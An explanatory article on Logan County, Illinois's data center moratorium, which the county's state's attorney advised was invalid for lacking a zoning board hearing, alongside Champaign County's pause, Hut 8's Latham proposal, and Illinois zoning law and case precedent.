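# Illinois County Data Center Moratoriums: Logan County's Invalidated Pause and the Mahomet Aquifer Dispute

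## What happened, and who decides on land use in rural Illinois?

Logan County is a farming county in central Illinois, northeast of the state capital, Springfield. On May 19, 2026, its elected county board, which makes the county's laws, voted to stop handling applications to build data centers for twelve months. A proposal by Hut 8 Corp., a publicly traded company based in Miami, to build a $5 billion data center on farmland near the village of Latham prompted this moratorium. On June 18, the county's own lawyer told the board that the moratorium was not binding because the board had skipped required steps. The county then accepted Hut 8's applications, according to a July report in Illinois Times, a Springfield weekly.

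Champaign County, farther east, adopted its own twelve-month moratorium on April 23, 2026. It covers new data centers with at least 10,000 square feet of processing area and gives a county task force time to write permanent rules, according to IPM Newsroom's *Champaign County Board approves 1-year data center moratorium* (2026). Residents' main worries were electricity and the Mahomet Aquifer, the underground water source that supplies the county. As late as September, the board's chair said that the county had no data centers planned, according to IPM Newsroom's *Champaign County residents share concerns about data centers* (2026).

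Logan County State's Attorney Bradley Hauge advised the county board that its moratorium was invalid; no court struck it down. Illinois Times wrote that he had "declared invalid" the pause and called this a "surprise ruling", which could suggest a court decision. But an Illinois state's attorney is the elected county prosecutor and the county government's legal adviser, not a judge. The board could in principle have disagreed and let a judge settle the matter. That would have been awkward, because the lawyer who would ordinarily defend the county had said the pause would not hold.

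In the spring, more than 100 people packed the Champaign County Board's chambers with signs reading "Protect Our Water", according to Bottar's *As people protest data centers across the Heartland, lawmakers rush to regulate*. The board approved the full one-year moratorium they asked for that same night. MPR News, a public radio service in Minnesota, carried the story weeks after the vote, so a reader could mistake the scene for a summer protest against a county that had not yet acted.

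### Data centers and farmland

A data center is a building or group of buildings full of servers, which are computers that store and process data for users elsewhere. Hut 8 develops large data centers for artificial intelligence, cloud storage and other heavy computing, according to the Springfield Business Journal. The industry usually describes a data center's size in megawatts of electrical power, because power limits how much computing it can do. A megawatt is one million watts and measures the rate at which a building draws electricity. Hut 8 proposed a data center development of 500 megawatts.

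A resident with nearly 20 years in technology told WAND, a Decatur television station, that 500 megawatts could power half a million to a million homes. That estimate is probably too high, because the average American home draws about 1.2 kilowatts over a year, which puts the figure nearer 400,000. A data center also does not always run at its full rating, but the project could still use more than thirty times as much electricity as all the homes in Logan County, which has just over 11,000.

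The industry measures data centers by power, but local rules do not always do so. Champaign County's moratorium uses floor area, with a low threshold of less than a quarter of an acre. In June, Logan County's board considered a data center ordinance that used power. The draft covered data centers of 20 megawatts or more until board member Keenan Leesman persuaded his colleagues to lower the threshold to 10. He worried that more efficient machines might one day let a sizable data center fall below the limit, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Logan County Board Votes Down Data Center Ordinance* (2026).

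The usual reason given for building data centers in rural areas is that they need a great deal of land, water and power, and rural areas often have all three, according to Brookings' *Reimagine Rural S3E9 Thomas and Davis West Virginia* (2025), a podcast episode about a similar proposal in Appalachia. About two-thirds of the data centers now planned in the United States are in rural communities, according to a Pew Research Center analysis that Bottar cites.

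Electricity seems to have mattered most to Hut 8 in Logan County. The company told residents that it preferred central Illinois to an area like Chicago because demand for power is much lower in central Illinois, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Hut 8 holds informational meeting on proposed Logan County data center*. Its application to the county stressed the nearby high-voltage transmission lines and fiber-optic networks. Suitable grid connections are scarcer in central Illinois than flat farmland, which is available almost everywhere, and this may be why Hut 8 kept returning to the same fields.

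### Zoning and the people who run it

Zoning divides land into districts and lists what an owner may build or do in each. In Illinois, a county's zoning normally covers only unincorporated land, meaning land outside any city or village. Cities and villages zone their own land. The Hut 8 site is in open country a mile or two west of Latham, so the county decides how it may be used. But a village can annex land, which brings it inside the village's boundaries and under its zoning. Hut 8 asked Latham to annex the site in July, according to Illinois Times' *End run for data center developer* (2026).

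The site is zoned for agriculture, which does not automatically allow a data center. There are three ways, varying in scope, to change how a piece of land may be used.

A text amendment changes the wording of the zoning ordinance, and so the rules for every parcel that wording covers. A county can use one to set requirements for all data centers on noise, water or distance from neighbors before anyone has applied to build. Champaign County's task force is drafting rules of this kind.

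A rezoning moves one parcel from one district to another, for instance from agricultural to industrial, without changing the zoning ordinance's wording. All the uses permitted in the new district are then permitted on that parcel. Land rezoned to industrial for a data center remains industrial even if the data center is never built.

A special use permit, which Logan County calls a conditional use, is narrower. The land stays zoned agricultural, and the county allows one specific use, usually with conditions. County officials who are nervous about a project are often more comfortable with this permit because they can enforce the conditions.

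Hut 8 applied for a rezoning and, as an alternative, for a conditional use. Illinois Times quotes from both requests. For the rezoning, Hut 8 argued that the power lines made an industrial district a "logical extension" of what was already there, and that farm zoning held back the county's tax base. For the conditional use, it argued that neighbors would notice no noise, odor or traffic once the data center was running. Opponents dispute that, especially the claim about noise.

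In Logan County, an application of either kind starts with the county zoning officer, Allan Green, who checks whether it is complete. The Regional Planning Commission and the zoning board of appeals (ZBA), an appointed body that holds hearings on zoning matters, then each vote on it. Both votes are advisory and go to the county board, which makes the final decision, according to Illinois Times' *Future uncertain for Logan County data center* (2026).

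The ZBA's recommendations did much to shape the text of Logan County's June ordinance but did not affect the outcome. The ZBA made six suggestions, and the county board's zoning committee accepted four, including one to protect the drainage tile under farm fields. The committee rejected a minimum distance of 500 feet between a data center and the property of neighbors not taking part in the project, preferring to let the board set the distance case by case. It also postponed a plan for dismantling a closed data center. On the night of the vote, the full board restored the 500-foot minimum, 9–2, and kept the power to require a greater distance. It then voted down the whole ordinance, 5–6.

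In April, Champaign County's Environment and Land Use Committee's proposal to shorten a data center moratorium from twelve months to nine was overruled by the full board, which restored the twelve months after dozens of residents spoke. Emily Rodriguez, the board member who proposed the change, said her biggest reason was that county staff could not finish the new rules in nine months. Some union representatives had argued that nine months was enough.

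The state's attorney is elected but has no vote in these land-use decisions. He has influence because county officials tend to follow his advice, and in Logan County that influence was considerable. When Hauge concluded that the moratorium was not binding, he advised the zoning office to accept Hut 8's applications and prepare for hearings, and the office did. A few weeks later he found technical mistakes in the applications, and the county took them off its August agendas over Hut 8's objections.

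### Home rule and granted powers

Logan County's elected board voted for a pause on data centers, then learned that its vote did not count. The vote was invalid because of how Illinois grants power to local governments.

The 1970 state constitution divides counties and municipalities into those with home rule and those without. Those with home rule may do anything that pertains to their own government and affairs unless the constitution or a state law limits them. Cities and villages with more than 25,000 people get home rule automatically, and smaller ones can adopt it by referendum. A county gets it only if it elects a chief executive officer and its voters have not opted out. Cook County, which contains Chicago, is the only county with home rule.

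Every other county, including Logan and Champaign, has only the powers that state law grants it, plus a short list in the constitution that mostly concerns taxes, debt and the form of local government. Courts also recognize powers that a grant necessarily implies, so the exact limits of a county's authority can be disputed. Logan County therefore needs a legal basis for anything it wants to do, while a home rule city can act unless something forbids it.

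Illinois counties get their zoning power from the state's Counties Code, which also sets the procedure for using it, including required hearings. A county board vote, however popular, cannot replace that procedure. A missed hearing before the zoning board of appeals (ZBA) could therefore put a whole moratorium in doubt.

The legislature can also narrow the land-use authority it has granted counties. At the May 19 meeting, Leesman argued for the data center by telling his colleagues that a law taking effect on June 1 would require Illinois counties to accept battery storage facilities under state rules. If Hut 8 left, he said, a battery project might take the same land, and the county would have less control over it, according to Lincoln Daily News' *One-year data center moratorium passes in Logan County* (2026).

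### Timeline

- December 23, 2025: Illinois Times publishes the first news of Hut 8's plan for Logan County.
- January 5, 2026: Hut 8 presents more details in Logan County. The board's zoning committee has moved its meeting to a courtroom with well over a hundred seats, and the public fills nearly all of them, according to Lincoln Daily News' *New Data Center Proposal Largely Unpopular* (2026).
- February 2026: Champaign County creates its data center task force.
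- February 24: The Logan County Board votes 9–2 for a first, 60-day moratorium.
- April 23: The Champaign County Board adopts its twelve-month moratorium. Illinois Times gives the vote as 11–3, while Bottar calls it unanimous.
- April 29: With the 60 days running out, the Logan County Board sends the question of an extension to its zoning committee.
- May 19: The Logan County Board adopts its twelve-month moratorium. Illinois Times reports the vote as 6–4, but Lincoln Daily News gives that as the tally on an amendment that lengthened the pause from 90 days. The final motion passed 6–3, after the board lost a member who was attending remotely. The same article concluded that the Hut 8 project "has ended".
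- June 18: Hauge advises the Logan County Board that the moratorium is not binding. That evening the board rejects the data center ordinance.
- June 29: Green deems Hut 8's new applications complete.
- July 28: Latham's village attorney announces the postponement of an August 3 meeting on annexing the site.
- July 31: Logan County cancels its August ZBA meeting, and Green says the applications have been "tabled". This is the last reported step in Logan County.
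- August 31: Champaign County's task force hears from residents who find its draft ordinance too weak. The draft still has to go through a board committee and the ZBA before the county board can vote, according to IPM Newsroom's *Champaign County officials say they can’t ban data centers* (2026).
- October 14: IPM Newsroom's *Champaign County Board passes resolution prohibiting tax breaks for data centers* (2026) reports the board's latest step.
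- Mid-April 2027: Champaign County's moratorium expires. If the board has not approved the new ordinance by then, developers can start sending in proposals without it.

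## How did Logan County's moratorium come to be declared invalid?

In December 2025, two online newspapers published a short legal notice about Hut 8's request that Logan County rezone about 250 acres of farmland a mile west of Latham from agricultural to industrial. The notice gave little more than the parcel numbers, according to Springfield Business Journal's *Data center seeks zoning approval in Logan County*. The Zoning Board of Appeals (ZBA) would hold a public hearing on January 8, and the county board could take its final vote as early as January 20.

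The county began handling Hut 8's request through its ordinary procedure. A bartender in Latham started a petition, and rumors about birth defects spread online. On December 29, before the hearing, the company withdrew the request so that residents could learn more. "I kind of talked them into it," Allan Green, the zoning officer, told Illinois Times. State's Attorney Bradley Hauge was already looking into whether the county could use a conditional use permit instead.

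### The Logan Prairie Data Center

Hut 8 plans to build three data halls near a large substation owned by Ameren, the local electric utility, and rent the space to technology companies. The company promises more than $5 billion in investment, about 1,500 construction jobs over 18 months and up to 200 permanent jobs, according to its project web page, *Logan Prairie Data Center*.

An intermediary for Hut 8 told Green in December that the project would create 100 permanent jobs, and in April the company said 100 to 200. Even 100 would matter in a county of about 28,000 people that had lost two colleges and a glass container plant since 2019. Building trade unions supported the project from early on, and Hut 8 signed a commitment in January to use local union labor.

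The promised tax revenue was much harder to judge. Hut 8 said the data center would pay an estimated maximum of $65 million a year in property taxes, averaged over 30 years. All property owners in Logan County combined pay about $55 million. Strategic Economic Research, a consulting firm that Hut 8 hired, made the estimate using project details that Hut 8 supplied.

Jennifer Bryant, who supervises the county's property assessments, said in the spring that Hut 8 had not given her enough information for a precise estimate. According to Springfield Business Journal, a comparison with the assessment of Meta's data center in DeKalb, in northern Illinois, suggested $245 million over 15 years, or about $16 million a year. That is a quarter of Hut 8's figure.

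Opponents also pointed to neighboring Sangamon County, where CyrusOne had won approval for a data center that would use more power than Hut 8's. Officials there expected $5 million to $6 million a year in new property taxes. CyrusOne put its construction cost at $500 million, a tenth of Hut 8's, and a Hut 8 official told Illinois Times that he did not know why the numbers were so far apart. Part of the difference may come from what each company counted. Illinois taxes land and buildings but not movable equipment, and servers can make up much of a data center's cost.

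On April 29, Hut 8's Gregory Irwin tried to settle the matter by guaranteeing the $65 million. He said the company would pay any shortfall in property taxes under a "community benefit agreement" and would write that commitment into its conditional use permit. Some board members doubted that the promise would last. Bob Sanders recalled that another company, Cresco, had agreed to pay into a county fund and later stopped. J. Lance Conahan worried that Hut 8 might sell the property or go out of business. Gil Turner replied that Hut 8 had promised to pay even then, though the promise would be less reliable in a bankruptcy than in a sale.

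Most of the tax money would not go to Latham. The site is in the Mount Pulaski school district, which collects $9 million to $10 million a year in property taxes and would gain a great deal even under the lower estimate. Latham's children attend school in a different district. "It doesn't benefit us in any way," the village president, Theo Allen, said of the project in December.

### The neighbors' objections

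Nobody spoke in favor of the data center during public comments on January 5, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Logan County community comments on proposed data center* (2026). Several people talked about noise, and one woman was especially worried about a low hum that people might feel more than hear. At an open house in February, Hut 8 mentioned both 65 decibels, a little louder than conversation, and 35, which it called quieter than a whisper. The higher figure may have been for the building and the lower one for nearby homes, but this is unclear from Lincoln Daily News' account. Both figures were in A-weighted decibels, a scale that gives little weight to low-pitched sound, so a limit on that scale could miss the hum.

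A resident two miles from the site said their well had run dry before and they did not want a large new user of groundwater nearby. Hut 8 answered that it would truck in the cooling water from outside the county, recirculate it through sealed pipes and replace it every four to seven years. Restrooms, sinks and landscaping would use up to about 9,000 gallons of local water a day.

Others objected to losing some of the best soil in the country's corn belt, or feared that one data center would attract more. In April, one speaker said developers were looking to build a dozen more around DeKalb after the city accepted one. James Glenn, the county board's chairman, thought this unlikely in Logan County because it has only one substation of the kind Hut 8 needs, but he said that could change if Ameren built more.

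The two sides' arguments about electricity prices were partly about different costs. Hut 8 promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its project required, so that Ameren would not recover the cost from households. But a very large customer can also raise the price of electricity for everyone on the regional grid. Logan County could not avoid that effect by turning Hut 8 away. The grid stretches from Canada to Louisiana, as Logan County's *Zoning/HUT 8 Questions and answers* (2026) notes, so a data center elsewhere could draw on the same supply.

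### A pause that suited the developer

In February, Glenn proposed a 90-day moratorium on data center applications, saying the county still had too many unanswered questions about Hut 8. The board had also been waiting to see whether the state would force counties to accept data centers, as it had with wind and solar farms, and that now looked less likely, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Proposed moratorium on data centers in Logan County* (2026).

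The county had no zoning rules written for data centers. It was drafting an ordinance, and admitted in its February question-and-answer sheet that this was "something we should have done months ago". In the same sheet, the county told residents that a zoning change of this kind requires a public hearing before the ZBA. The board does not seem to have considered the legal question of whether a moratorium counts as such a change before voting.

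The board spent much of its February 24 meeting on how long the pause should last. Kevin Knauer, whose district includes Latham, wanted 180 days so the county could see what the legislature did. His amendment failed 4–7. Some members feared that even 90 days would drive Hut 8 away, and they asked Irwin to speak. He said that once Ameren was ready, probably in April, Hut 8 would have 45 days to start paying for grid upgrades. A 60-day pause would probably let the project continue, he said, but a 90-day pause would end it. The board voted 10–1 to shorten the pause to 60 days, then passed the moratorium, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Logan County Board votes for 60-day data center moratorium* (2026).

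The motion also included money for a law firm, Brown, Hay & Stephens, to advise on the data center ordinance. It called for hiring an expert to report on water, electricity and other effects, but the report was never produced. Michael DeRoss, the member who had led work on the ordinance, resigned in the spring after opponents accused him of taking bribes and someone threatened his life.

When the 60 days ran out in late April, Glenn told the board that it did not need to extend them right away. He said Hut 8 would still have to apply for a rezoning, and the ZBA would have to give public notice and hold a hearing, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Logan County Board Sends Data Center Moratorium Back to Committee* (2026). Three weeks later, the board adopted a moratorium without going to the ZBA.

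No pause was in force during those three weeks, so Hut 8 could have applied. It may have been waiting for the new ordinance, which would have let it seek a conditional use permit instead of a rezoning.

### Twelve months

In early May, the county sent its draft data center ordinance to the Regional Planning Commission and the ZBA for advice. The proposal for a new moratorium went through fewer steps. The county board's own zoning committee approved a 90-day version on May 13, and the full board took it up on May 19.

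Conahan immediately moved to make the moratorium twelve months long, which he said was the length other counties were proposing. He said the county had promised to do a study during the first pause, had not done it, and needed the time. Turner proposed instead that the pause last only until the board passed its data center ordinance, but that proposal failed, 4–6. Conahan's amendment then passed, 6–4, and the same six members carried the final motion.

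Some of the audience did object to the procedure that night, but their complaint was about whether the board should vote on Turner's amendment before Conahan's. Hauge was not at the meeting, and Vice Chairman Dale Nelson, who was running it in Glenn's absence, checked with the county clerk.

For a few weeks, the moratorium seemed to have stopped the project. Hut 8 had told the county before the vote that it had about two weeks left to commit to Ameren. Lincoln Daily News' *Special Regular Board meeting* (2026) reports that Green told residents on June 4 that the company had lost its contract with Ameren because of the moratorium and would have to wait two years to reapply. But Hut 8 filed new applications before the end of June, so either the deadline was less firm than it had sounded or the company had found a way around it.

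### Hut 8's email and Hauge's advice

In June, some board members wanted to reconsider the moratorium after the announcement that Logan Correctional Center would close, eliminating more than 400 jobs. Nelson said the county should think about what it could do with $65 million. He leaned toward supporting Hut 8, whose permanent jobs he expected to pay an average of $100,000 a year. Conahan called the effort a "sham" and wanted to put data centers on the November ballot. Rachel Stechman, who founded a local group that opposed the project, said residents felt betrayed.

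Hut 8 told WAND that it was disappointed by the moratorium but respected the board's authority, according to *Logan County Board weighs future of Hut 8 moratorium*, published on the night of June 15. Nelson told Illinois Times that the next day, Hut 8 emailed county officials to argue that the board had approved the moratorium improperly and that it was not binding. Nelson said the company also threatened legal action if the county kept enforcing it.

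On June 18, the county board opened its regular meeting and then met with Hauge in a room behind the courtroom to discuss "probable, imminent or pending litigation". The closed session lasted about 50 minutes, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Logan County Board regular June meeting* (2026). Hauge advised the board during the session that it had not followed the proper procedure and that the moratorium was not legally binding.

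He later explained in an email to Illinois Times, which paraphrased it, that any proposed moratorium should have gone first to the ZBA for an advisory vote and then to public hearings before the county board considered it for final passage. The board had taken neither step.

Hauge objected only to the procedure. He did not dispute the county's power to pause data center applications, the twelve-month length or the board's reasons. If he was right, the board could have started again with the ZBA and passed the same moratorium properly. But that would probably have taken weeks, and Hut 8 was ready to apply.

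The first moratorium also lacked a ZBA vote, yet it stood for its full 60 days. Illinois Times asked Hauge why he had not found it invalid at the time, but he did not respond. Perhaps nobody had asked him then whether it was valid. Hut 8 had no application pending in February and had told the board it could accept 60 days, so it had less reason to complain about the first moratorium than about the 12-month one.

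Nelson did not blame Hauge, but said the members who backed the May moratorium should have checked with the state's attorney first. His criticism seems fair, but it also applies to him, because he voted for the February pause.

### The ordinance fails

After the closed session, the board returned to a courtroom full of people who did not know what Hauge had said, though some had heard rumors. Amanda Maxheimer, a founder of Sustain Logan County Communities, another group opposed to the project, told the board that Hut 8 was claiming the moratorium might not be enforceable and threatening to sue. She said no board member had told the public about the threat.

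The board then took up the data center ordinance. It would have allowed data centers on farmland as a conditional use and required an impact study before the county granted any permit. The board would choose the firm, and the developer would pay for the study, which had to cover noise, light, water and environmental concerns.

Keenan Leesman persuaded his colleagues to add a "baseline study" of conditions before construction, so that the county could measure later changes against it. He also got them to apply both state and county noise standards. Another amendment added health to the list of subjects. Sanders asked whether so many changes meant the ordinance needed another legal review. Hauge, who was in the audience, said everything was fine so far.

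The ordinance failed, 5–6, and its opponents in the audience cheered. The six members who voted against it were the same six who had passed the twelve-month moratorium: Conahan, Fitzpatrick, Knauer, Kuhlman, Sanders and Wessbecher. Nelson had hoped Hauge's advice would persuade some of them to accept the ordinance, so that the county would have protections in place before Hut 8 applied.

The project's strongest critics on the board voted down the rules that would have restrained it, just after hearing that their moratorium was not binding. But the ordinance would also have made data centers easier to approve. Nelson had told WAND at the start of June that developers would no longer need a formal rezoning under it, and Glenn had warned in April that the county could not refuse a company that met every requirement in an ordinance. A member who wanted no data center at all therefore had some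 reason to prefer no ordinance. Several residents had also called the draft too weak.

### What the county lost

Hut 8 submitted its applications in late June, and Green deemed them complete on June 29. WAND's *State's attorney* seems to have been the first news report that the moratorium was invalid. It appeared on the evening of June 30, twelve days after Hauge's advice. Until then, opponents of the project thought they had plenty of time to win over a majority of the board or to push for a stronger ordinance. "This moratorium situation is the biggest punch to the gut," Maxheimer told Illinois Times.

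The county board still had the final vote on both applications and could reject them. But it had less time to decide, since the vote could now come as early as August, and less bargaining power if it wanted to approve them.

According to Logan County, its existing rules placed few restrictions on the use of industrial land, and none would have stopped a data center. Glenn had said in February that without an ordinance, a developer would need only rezoned land and a building permit. The ordinance would have required Hut 8 to pay for an impact study and meet standards on noise and drainage. Now the county would have to ask for these things. Nelson thought Hut 8 might agree to many of them anyway, but said the ordinance would have given the county more leverage.

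Hut 8's own promises had the same weakness, because a rezoning alone would include none of them. The company had said that its limits on noise and water use, its money for tearing down an abandoned data center and its $65 million guarantee would go into a conditional use permit, which the county could enforce. Without that permit, the county would need a separate agreement. Hut 8 did request one as an alternative to rezoning, but Springfield Business Journal had reported in the spring that rezoning would be the company's only option unless the county passed the new ordinance.

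## Was the state's attorney right about the law?

Hauge was probably right. Illinois appellate courts have at least twice thrown out a pause on building permits because a city or village skipped the steps for amending its zoning ordinance, and counties have to follow nearly the same steps. But the zoning in both cases already allowed the project, while Hut 8 wanted to build on farmland that wasn't zoned for it. There seems to be no Illinois ruling on a county's pause on data center applications, so a judge could have disagreed with him.

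### How a county changes its zoning rules

The main rule is section 5-12014 of the state's Counties Code, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment of regulations and districts*. The legislature last changed it in 2013. A county board may amend its zoning regulations by ordinance or resolution, but only after a hearing before the ZBA. Logan County's *Zoning Ordinance* (2022), in a version that includes amendments up to June 2021, adds some steps. For a text amendment, the two sets of rules work together like this:

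1. The county board or the county's zoning officials propose the change. Landowners can petition the county as well, at least to rezone property.
2. The zoning officer sends the proposal to the Regional Planning Commission, which can make a recommendation but does not have to.
3. The county publishes the time and place of a hearing in a local newspaper at least 15 days ahead.
4. The ZBA holds the hearing in the courthouse or another county building, then makes a recommendation.
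5. The county board considers the recommendation and approves, changes or rejects the amendment.

A simple majority is normally enough, but it has to be a majority of all the elected members, including anyone absent. In *1940 LLC v. The County of McHenry* (2012), the Illinois Appellate Court agreed with McHenry County that a rezoning had failed with 11 votes in favor, because it needed 13.

The vote count might have been a second problem for Logan County. The May moratorium got six votes when the board had eleven members and one empty seat, left by Michael DeRoss's resignation. Six is a majority of eleven but only half of twelve. It isn't clear whether an empty seat counts, and neither Hauge nor Hut 8 seems to have raised the point.

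Written protests can raise the requirement to three-quarters of all the members, which in Logan County means nine votes. A protest against a text amendment needs signatures from 5 percent of the county's landowners or a resolution from the nearest city or village with its own zoning. A township that has a planning commission can also force the higher vote by objecting within 30 days of the hearing. So one town council could have blocked a moratorium that only six board members supported. Logan County's ordinance contains much the same protest rules, which a consultant proposed copying from the state statute, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Public hearing introduces Logan County zoning language modernization*.

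Hauge's explanation fits these rules except for the order of the steps. Illinois Times paraphrased him as putting the ZBA's advisory vote before the public hearings, but the ZBA holds the hearing first. State law requires only the hearing, and Logan County's own ordinance requires the recommendation. None of this affects his conclusion, because the May moratorium had neither a hearing nor a recommendation.

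The county board's own zoning committee, chaired by Dale Nelson, voted for a 90-day moratorium on May 13. WAND's *Logan County approves 90-day moratorium on large data centers amid resident concerns* (2026) calls the committee a "Logan County Zoning Board," which could give the impression that Hauge had his facts wrong. Counties can't choose a committee like this to hold the hearing, though a city might have been able to. The Illinois General Assembly's *65 ILCS 5/11-13-14*, the matching rule for cities and villages, allows the hearing to take place before any commission or committee that the local government designates.

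The board knew the proper route for changing its zoning rules. Lincoln Daily News reported that in early May, James Glenn explained that the data center ordinance would go from committee to the ZBA and the planning commission, then to lawyers including Hauge, and finally to the full board. The moratorium skipped the steps between the committee and the full board. Members may have considered moratoriums routine. Lincoln Daily News reported that the county already had a pause on battery storage applications when they voted for the first data center pause in February.

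### Was the moratorium a zoning amendment?

The hearing requirement applies only to amendments. If a moratorium is something else, Hauge was wrong.

The best evidence for the state's attorney's view is in Logan County's zoning ordinance. Under it, the zoning officer "shall refer" a rezoning request to the planning commission, and "shall" is defined as mandatory. The officer must also send an application for one of the conditional uses listed for the agricultural district to the zoning board of appeals "without delay". Allan Green, the zoning officer, could not follow those instructions and also hold an application for twelve months. The moratorium therefore suspended part of the ordinance, which the board could do only by amending it.

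The moratorium also went beyond farmland. Glenn had said that a developer with industrial land would need only a building permit. Lincoln Daily News described the May motion as a moratorium "on data centers in Logan County", which seems broad enough to cover building permits. If so, the board had temporarily banned data centers on land where its ordinance allowed them. It's hard to see that as anything but a change to the zoning rules.

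Champaign County treated its own pause as a zoning amendment from the beginning. Its planning staff, with help from the county's state's attorney's office, drafted the pause as a change to the table of permitted uses and a new section of the zoning ordinance (Campo and Hall, 2026, *Case 196-AT-26 Preliminary Memorandum*). This gives Hauge some support, but not much, because a careful county might hold a hearing even if the law didn't require one.

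There is a reasonable argument on the other side, that the moratorium only postponed a vote and left the zoning rules unchanged. Hut 8's site was zoned for agriculture before the moratorium and stayed that way. No landowner has a right to a rezoning, so the board could have turned down the company's request, and it seems strange that it couldn't put off the vote for a year. The board also acted on a motion, while Logan County's ordinance calls for amendments "by ordinance", so the members may never have thought they were amending anything.

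This argument would work better for a narrower kind of pause. In February, a Sangamon County Board committee rejected, 4–5, a six-month moratorium on final zoning decisions for data centers, according to Springfield Business Journal. Under that proposal, developers could still have applied and gone through hearings, and only the county board's final vote would have been delayed. Logan County's ordinance sets no deadline for its own board's final vote. But Logan County stopped applications before they reached the planning commission or the ZBA, and the ordinance tells the zoning officer what to do at that stage.

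Supporters of the moratorium could also point to a very similar measure in Linn County, Iowa. In July, the county's supervisors voted 2–1 for a resolution imposing an 18-month pause on new applications to rezone land for large data centers, according to Corridor Business Journal's *Linn County data center moratorium approved*. However, Iowa gives its counties home rule and has its own zoning statute, so an Illinois judge would probably not give the example much weight.

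Another possible defense is that the public had already commented. Residents spoke for more than two hours at the April 29 meeting alone, but most of them wanted a moratorium. A landowner who hoped to sell to a data center company might have had only 48 hours' notice of the May vote, because the board doesn't have to post its agenda any earlier. A zoning hearing would have required at least 15 days' notice.

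### What Illinois courts have done about similar pauses

In the spring of 1966, a developer agreed to buy three house lots in River Forest, a suburb of Chicago, for $195,000. It planned to build a 39-unit condominium, which the zoning allowed. In June, some residents asked the village to rezone the block for two-family houses. A week later, at a special meeting, the village passed an "interim ordinance" without notice or a hearing. The ordinance stopped building permits for three months once a proposed zoning change had gone to the zoning board.

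In *Lancaster Development, Limited v. Village of River Forest*, the Appellate Court of Illinois agreed with a trial judge that the interim ordinance was void and that the village had to issue the permit. The judges thought the village had tried to suspend its zoning ordinance without following the state's procedure for amending one.

They relied on an earlier case from Park Ridge, another Chicago suburb, where Phillips Petroleum wanted to build a gas station on land zoned for that use. The city council set up a commission to study the city's zoning and passed a resolution telling the building department to refuse all gas station permits until the commission finished. The appellate court found the resolution void and added that an ordinance would have been no better, because the council could change its zoning only by strictly following the state statute.

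Both pauses resemble Logan County's, because the governments stopped issuing permits to gain time to consider new rules. River Forest's pause was a quarter as long as the one Logan County adopted in May, so a court probably wouldn't uphold a moratorium just because it was short. The county's 60-day pause in February therefore looks legally doubtful too.

The state's hearing rule for cities and villages is close to the one for counties. Both statutes contain the phrase "no such amendments shall be made without a hearing". The two decisions came before the 1970 constitution created home rule. A home rule city might now argue that it can set its own procedure, but Logan County couldn't, because it has no home rule.

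These cases may not settle the matter, mainly because both developers were entitled to build under the existing zoning and the pauses took that right away. Hut 8 lost only the chance to ask for a rezoning, at least for a year. A judge might find that this difference matters, although the wording of Logan County's ordinance suggests that applicants have a right to have their requests considered. The difference would certainly affect what Hut 8 could win. The River Forest developer got its permit, while Hut 8 could have expected only an order to process its applications.

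If the moratorium was an amendment, the lack of a hearing almost certainly made it void. In an earlier case, a Chicago City Council committee postponed a hearing on a proposed rezoning in October 1966. A year later it treated the hearing as if it had taken place, and the council approved the change. Neighbors sued, and an appellate court voided the rezoning, citing two Illinois Supreme Court decisions from the early 1960s for the rule that a zoning amendment passed without a public hearing is void.

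Courts have been more lenient about the quality of the notice. In the 1970s, for instance, an appellate court accepted a county's notice of general zoning changes because a reasonably diligent person could have used it to find out more. That leniency would not have helped Logan County, because its ZBA never considered the moratorium.

### How much Hauge's opinion counted

Hauge's advice did not repeal the moratorium, because only a court can give a binding ruling on whether a county measure is valid. The board could have told Green to keep refusing Hut 8's applications, and Green could have refused them on his own.

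Officials usually follow the advice anyway, partly because the lawyer who gives it will have to defend them. In *Village of Woodridge v. County of Du Page* (1986), a village challenged a county zoning ordinance, and the county's state's attorney and one of his assistants argued for the county and lost on appeal. Hauge would have had the same job if Hut 8 had sued, and the company's lawyers could have quoted his own explanation of what the board did wrong. The board could not simply have replaced him for the case, because Illinois courts limit a county board's freedom to hire private lawyers for the state's attorney's work.

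A county that adopts a moratorium against legal advice can be sued, as Hill County, Texas, was. In 2026, its commissioners voted 3–2 to pause data center construction against the county attorney's advice, according to the developer's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026). The official presiding over the meeting had remarked, "it's illegal." The developer, RCM Hill, had contracts to buy more than 800 acres and sued in federal court on May 27. The county rescinded the moratorium soon afterward, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

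But Hill County had a more basic problem than Logan County. RCM Hill argued that the county had "exceeded its lawful powers". Texas cities can zone land, but Texas counties generally can't block development, so another hearing would not have saved the moratorium. Illinois lets its counties zone, which includes deciding what uses to allow in each district. If a county can forbid a use permanently by amending its ordinance, it can presumably forbid one for a year the same way.

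The Park Ridge decision partly supports this reading. The court found nothing in state law that let the city suspend its zoning ordinance, but it accepted that the city could amend the ordinance by following the statute. Still, section 5-12014 does not mention moratoriums, and a developer could argue that the power to amend zoning rules does not include the power to stop considering applications. Hauge objected only to the procedure and does not seem to have taken a position on that argument.

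### Who could have gone to court

While the county was enforcing the moratorium, Hut 8 was the obvious party to challenge it. A landowner who wanted to sell to the company might also have had a case. Once Hauge advised the zoning office to accept the applications, Hut 8 had no reason to sue.

From then on, only the moratorium's supporters had a reason to go to court. They could have asked a judge to declare it valid and order the county to stop processing applications. People other than developers have also brought zoning disputes to court. A homeowners' association sued Cook County over a zoning amendment in the 1970s, and the village of Northbrook, about a mile and a half from the site, joined the case, according to LexPlug's *Forestview Homeowners Ass'n v. County of Cook*. In a Peoria County case, opponents of a zoning amendment argued that it violated an earlier version of section 5-12014.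 They lost at trial, but the appellate court reversed in an opinion by Stouder.

Unlike those plaintiffs, who wanted to overturn a county's decision, supporters of Logan County's moratorium would have been defending one, and would have had to persuade a judge that the missing hearing didn't matter. They would also have needed to show a personal stake in the outcome, and people living next to the site would have had the best chance of doing so.

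Even a lawsuit by close neighbors can be dismissed before trial. Several people living within about a mile of the site of Sangamon County's first very large data center sued over the county's approval of it. The county defended its decision at a court hearing in September (Raju, 2026, *County Board defends data center approval in court*). On November 6, Circuit Judge Adam Giganti dismissed the case, noting that the county board has authority over zoning (Raju, 2026, *Judge dismisses county's first data center lawsuit*). Because the case was about an approval, we can't infer from it how he would rule on a moratorium.

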